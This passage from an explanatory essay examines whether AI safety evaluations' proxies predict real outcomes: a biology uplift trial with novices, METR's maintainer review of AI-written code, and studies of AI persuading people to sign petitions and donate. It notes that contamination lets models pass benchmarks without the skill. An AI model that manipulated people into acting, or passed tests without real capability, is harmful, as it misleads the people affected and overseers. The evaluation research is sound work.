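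Hong and colleagues chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the VCT. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so they can't explain a lack of benefit.

Hong and colleagues preregistered success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as their main outcome. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

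The results for single tasks were more favourable to the models. The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without, and the share of each group that reached a milestone partway through the task:

| Task | Ratio of success rates | Milestone, with models | Milestone, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.05 | – | – |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 28.6% | 23.7% |
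| Virus production | 1.54 | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 18.2% | 9.2% |

No difference in task success was statistically significant among all 153 people. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding in the model group and 55.3% in the other group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

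After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Their estimate for finishing all three core tasks was 1.32 times as likely.

After the laboratory work, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark reliably. They did this before learning who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

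### Different verdicts from the same trial

An evaluator who relies on the registered outcome would call this trial reassuring, because slightly fewer people finished with the models than without them. Hong and colleagues had committed to that measure before they saw any results.

But the trial had a poor chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the real rates were far lower. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of a significant result. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore 64% if the models doubled the odds and about 95% if they had no effect. If an evaluator had thought these two possibilities equally likely, the non-significant result would, by Bayes' rule, lower the probability of doubled odds from 50% to 40%.

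Someone who gives credit for partial progress could call the trial mildly alarming. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed the step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The extra progress could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

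The figure of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps follow one another, and a group in which more people start a task is likely to stay ahead at each later step. Some steps also required no correct work, since people got credit for reporting that they had started and for requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In the cloning task, the model group made its first requests sooner but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the other group.

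A precautionary evaluator would look at which effects the trial rules out. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example, but it can't rule out a doubling. Whether the result counts as a pass depends on the limit the developer chose, and Hong and colleagues hadn't designed the trial to test a particular limit.

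Even the stronger claim applies only to the novices and models in the trial. Those models were more than a year old by late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. A cautious evaluator would therefore keep the safeguards on newer models. That seems right for release decisions, but the trial is still the better evidence on whether the 2025 exam scores meant novices could do the work.

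### Why the exam scores didn't carry over

Experts write most benchmark questions, using technical language and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have caught these errors, but the participants had little basis for doing so.

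Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description. Over time, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

The participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped much. Better training could have helped, and novices may become more skilled with practice.

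The trial could also have overstated or understated the danger for reasons unrelated to the models. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and get help from other people.

### Automated tests and the people who accept code

In software, researchers can compare a proxy directly with the outcome it stands in for. Many coding benchmarks count a model's code as correct if it passes automated tests. On a real project, maintainers decide whether to *merge* (accept) the code.

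METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to compare whether code passes automated tests with whether it is ready to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. Its code often worked but wasn't ready to use because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality.

In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from 500 real software issues. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

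Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval, for example, scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

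METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still roughly half of those from the automated tests, so near misses don't explain the whole gap.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid changes, by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one. In this small sample, passing the tests was almost necessary for acceptance but far from sufficient. A fail was therefore much more informative than a pass, as in the first row of the Bayes table.

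How much this gap matters for safety depends on what evaluators want to predict. If they want to know whether a model can automate software research, it matters whether colleagues could use and maintain its code. An attacker can ignore a project's style rules, so a change rejected for untidiness might still work in an attack. But maintainers also rejected changes that didn't fix the problem or that broke other code, and those faults could make an attack fail too.

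The automated tests could also miss progress. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests didn't measure.

The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better.

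A proxy can also become less reliable over time. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which means that models have seen its problems or solutions during training. A model can then pass without having the skill, so a pass becomes weaker evidence even if the score is still well below 100%. OpenAI had found the benchmark useful when it was new, and it treats progress on such tasks as an important part of its safety framework.

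### Opinions, petitions and donations

Persuasion researchers can also observe real outcomes, as long as the stakes are low. The outcome of interest is usually behaviour, such as voting or giving money, but most researchers measure attitudes by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both a proxy and the real outcome. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

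The models also changed attitudes, but an approach's effect on attitudes was a poor predictor of its effect on signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but of the eight strategies it raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques raised them the most, by 23.7 points.

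One possible reason is that the two measures picked up changes in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among those who already had. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would miss a model's ability to get supporters to act.

The correlations are uncertain because they rest on few data points. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The attitude test still correctly showed that the models could persuade people, but it was weak at ranking them, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

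*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In a test of political attitudes, the canvassers moved people by 6.9 points and AI moved them by 5.9 points more, so AI was nearly twice as effective. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3%, more than three times as much.

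If the two experiments are comparable, the attitude test would therefore have understated AI's advantage at raising money. They may not be comparable, because the donation experiment used a single model with instructions designed to get people to act, while the attitude experiment used several models that relied on information. AI clearly raised more than the canvassers, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the estimate for the canvassers' donations is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 11.6%.

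The size of the effect depended heavily on when the researchers measured it. About four and a half months later, they offered the same people another £1 bonus and could detect no effect from either AI or the canvassers. AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The immediate result is the right measure if the evaluation is about donations made at the end of a conversation. But an evaluator concerned with lasting changes in public opinion will greatly overstate the danger by measuring only then, unless repeated conversations renew the effect.

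These donations are themselves a proxy for more serious decisions. People may give away part of an unexpected pound more readily than they would give away their savings or change their vote, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid them to take part in the conversation. Both studies used only real people, so neither shows whether the simulated targets in Anthropic's inconclusive manipulation test were easier to influence than real ones. A developer could test this by giving the same model the same instructions with both kinds of target and comparing the results.

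### Measuring uplift directly

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure uplift directly because exams and automated tests can mislead. In the biology trial, people's choices about what to ask and which answers to believe may have caused much of the difference between the models' exam scores and what people achieved.

The main objection is the amount of work involved. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 23,000 hours of laboratory work in total. Trials also need many more people to detect smaller effects. In that trial, 6.6% of people succeeded without a model. At that rate, by a standard approximation, the 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend requires about 50 people per group for a fivefold rise and about 450 for a doubling. The trial was therefore big enough to detect a fivefold rise, but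 it would have needed almost six times as many people to detect a doubling.

Evaluators could use a smaller sample if they chose an easier task, since a higher success rate makes differences easier to detect. But success at an easier task is weaker evidence of danger. They could also count completed steps, but then they would need to show that completing more steps predicts completing the whole task.

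Trials are also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released two newer generations of its leading model. A developer that had to wait for such a trial before every release would either stop releasing models or rely on results from old ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from cheaper tests. Researchers would run trials on some models, fit an equation that relates uplift to benchmark scores, and use it to estimate uplift for new models:

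$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is how much uplift changes when that score rises by one point. Developers would run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift is worryingly high.

This is a sensible way to reuse trials, but little of the data it needs exists. Each trial of a model supplies only one value of *U*, and an equation with several benchmarks needs many. Saturated benchmarks add little because new models' scores on them barely differ. The forecast would also be least reliable for a model much more capable than any in the data, which is when a developer would most need it.

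They also propose checking whether performance on one proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks before using it to predict performance on a dangerous one. Their example of an acceptable standard is that the proxy explains at least 25% of the variation in the other task. That is a low standard, since a correlation of only 0.5 would meet it. It might be enough for deciding which models to study further, but a developer would need a better predictor before relying on a low score to release a model without safeguards.

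Even with more money, the most realistic trial would have to stop short of the target or replace part of it for ethical reasons. Participants might also learn dangerous skills from a realistic trial, and its published methods could help others. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that government AI institutes hold the plans for such trials in a secure register, where independent experts could review them before the work starts.

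Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of before each release. The developer would still have to rely on cheaper tests for models released between trials, and could use the latest trial to check how well those tests had predicted what people could do.
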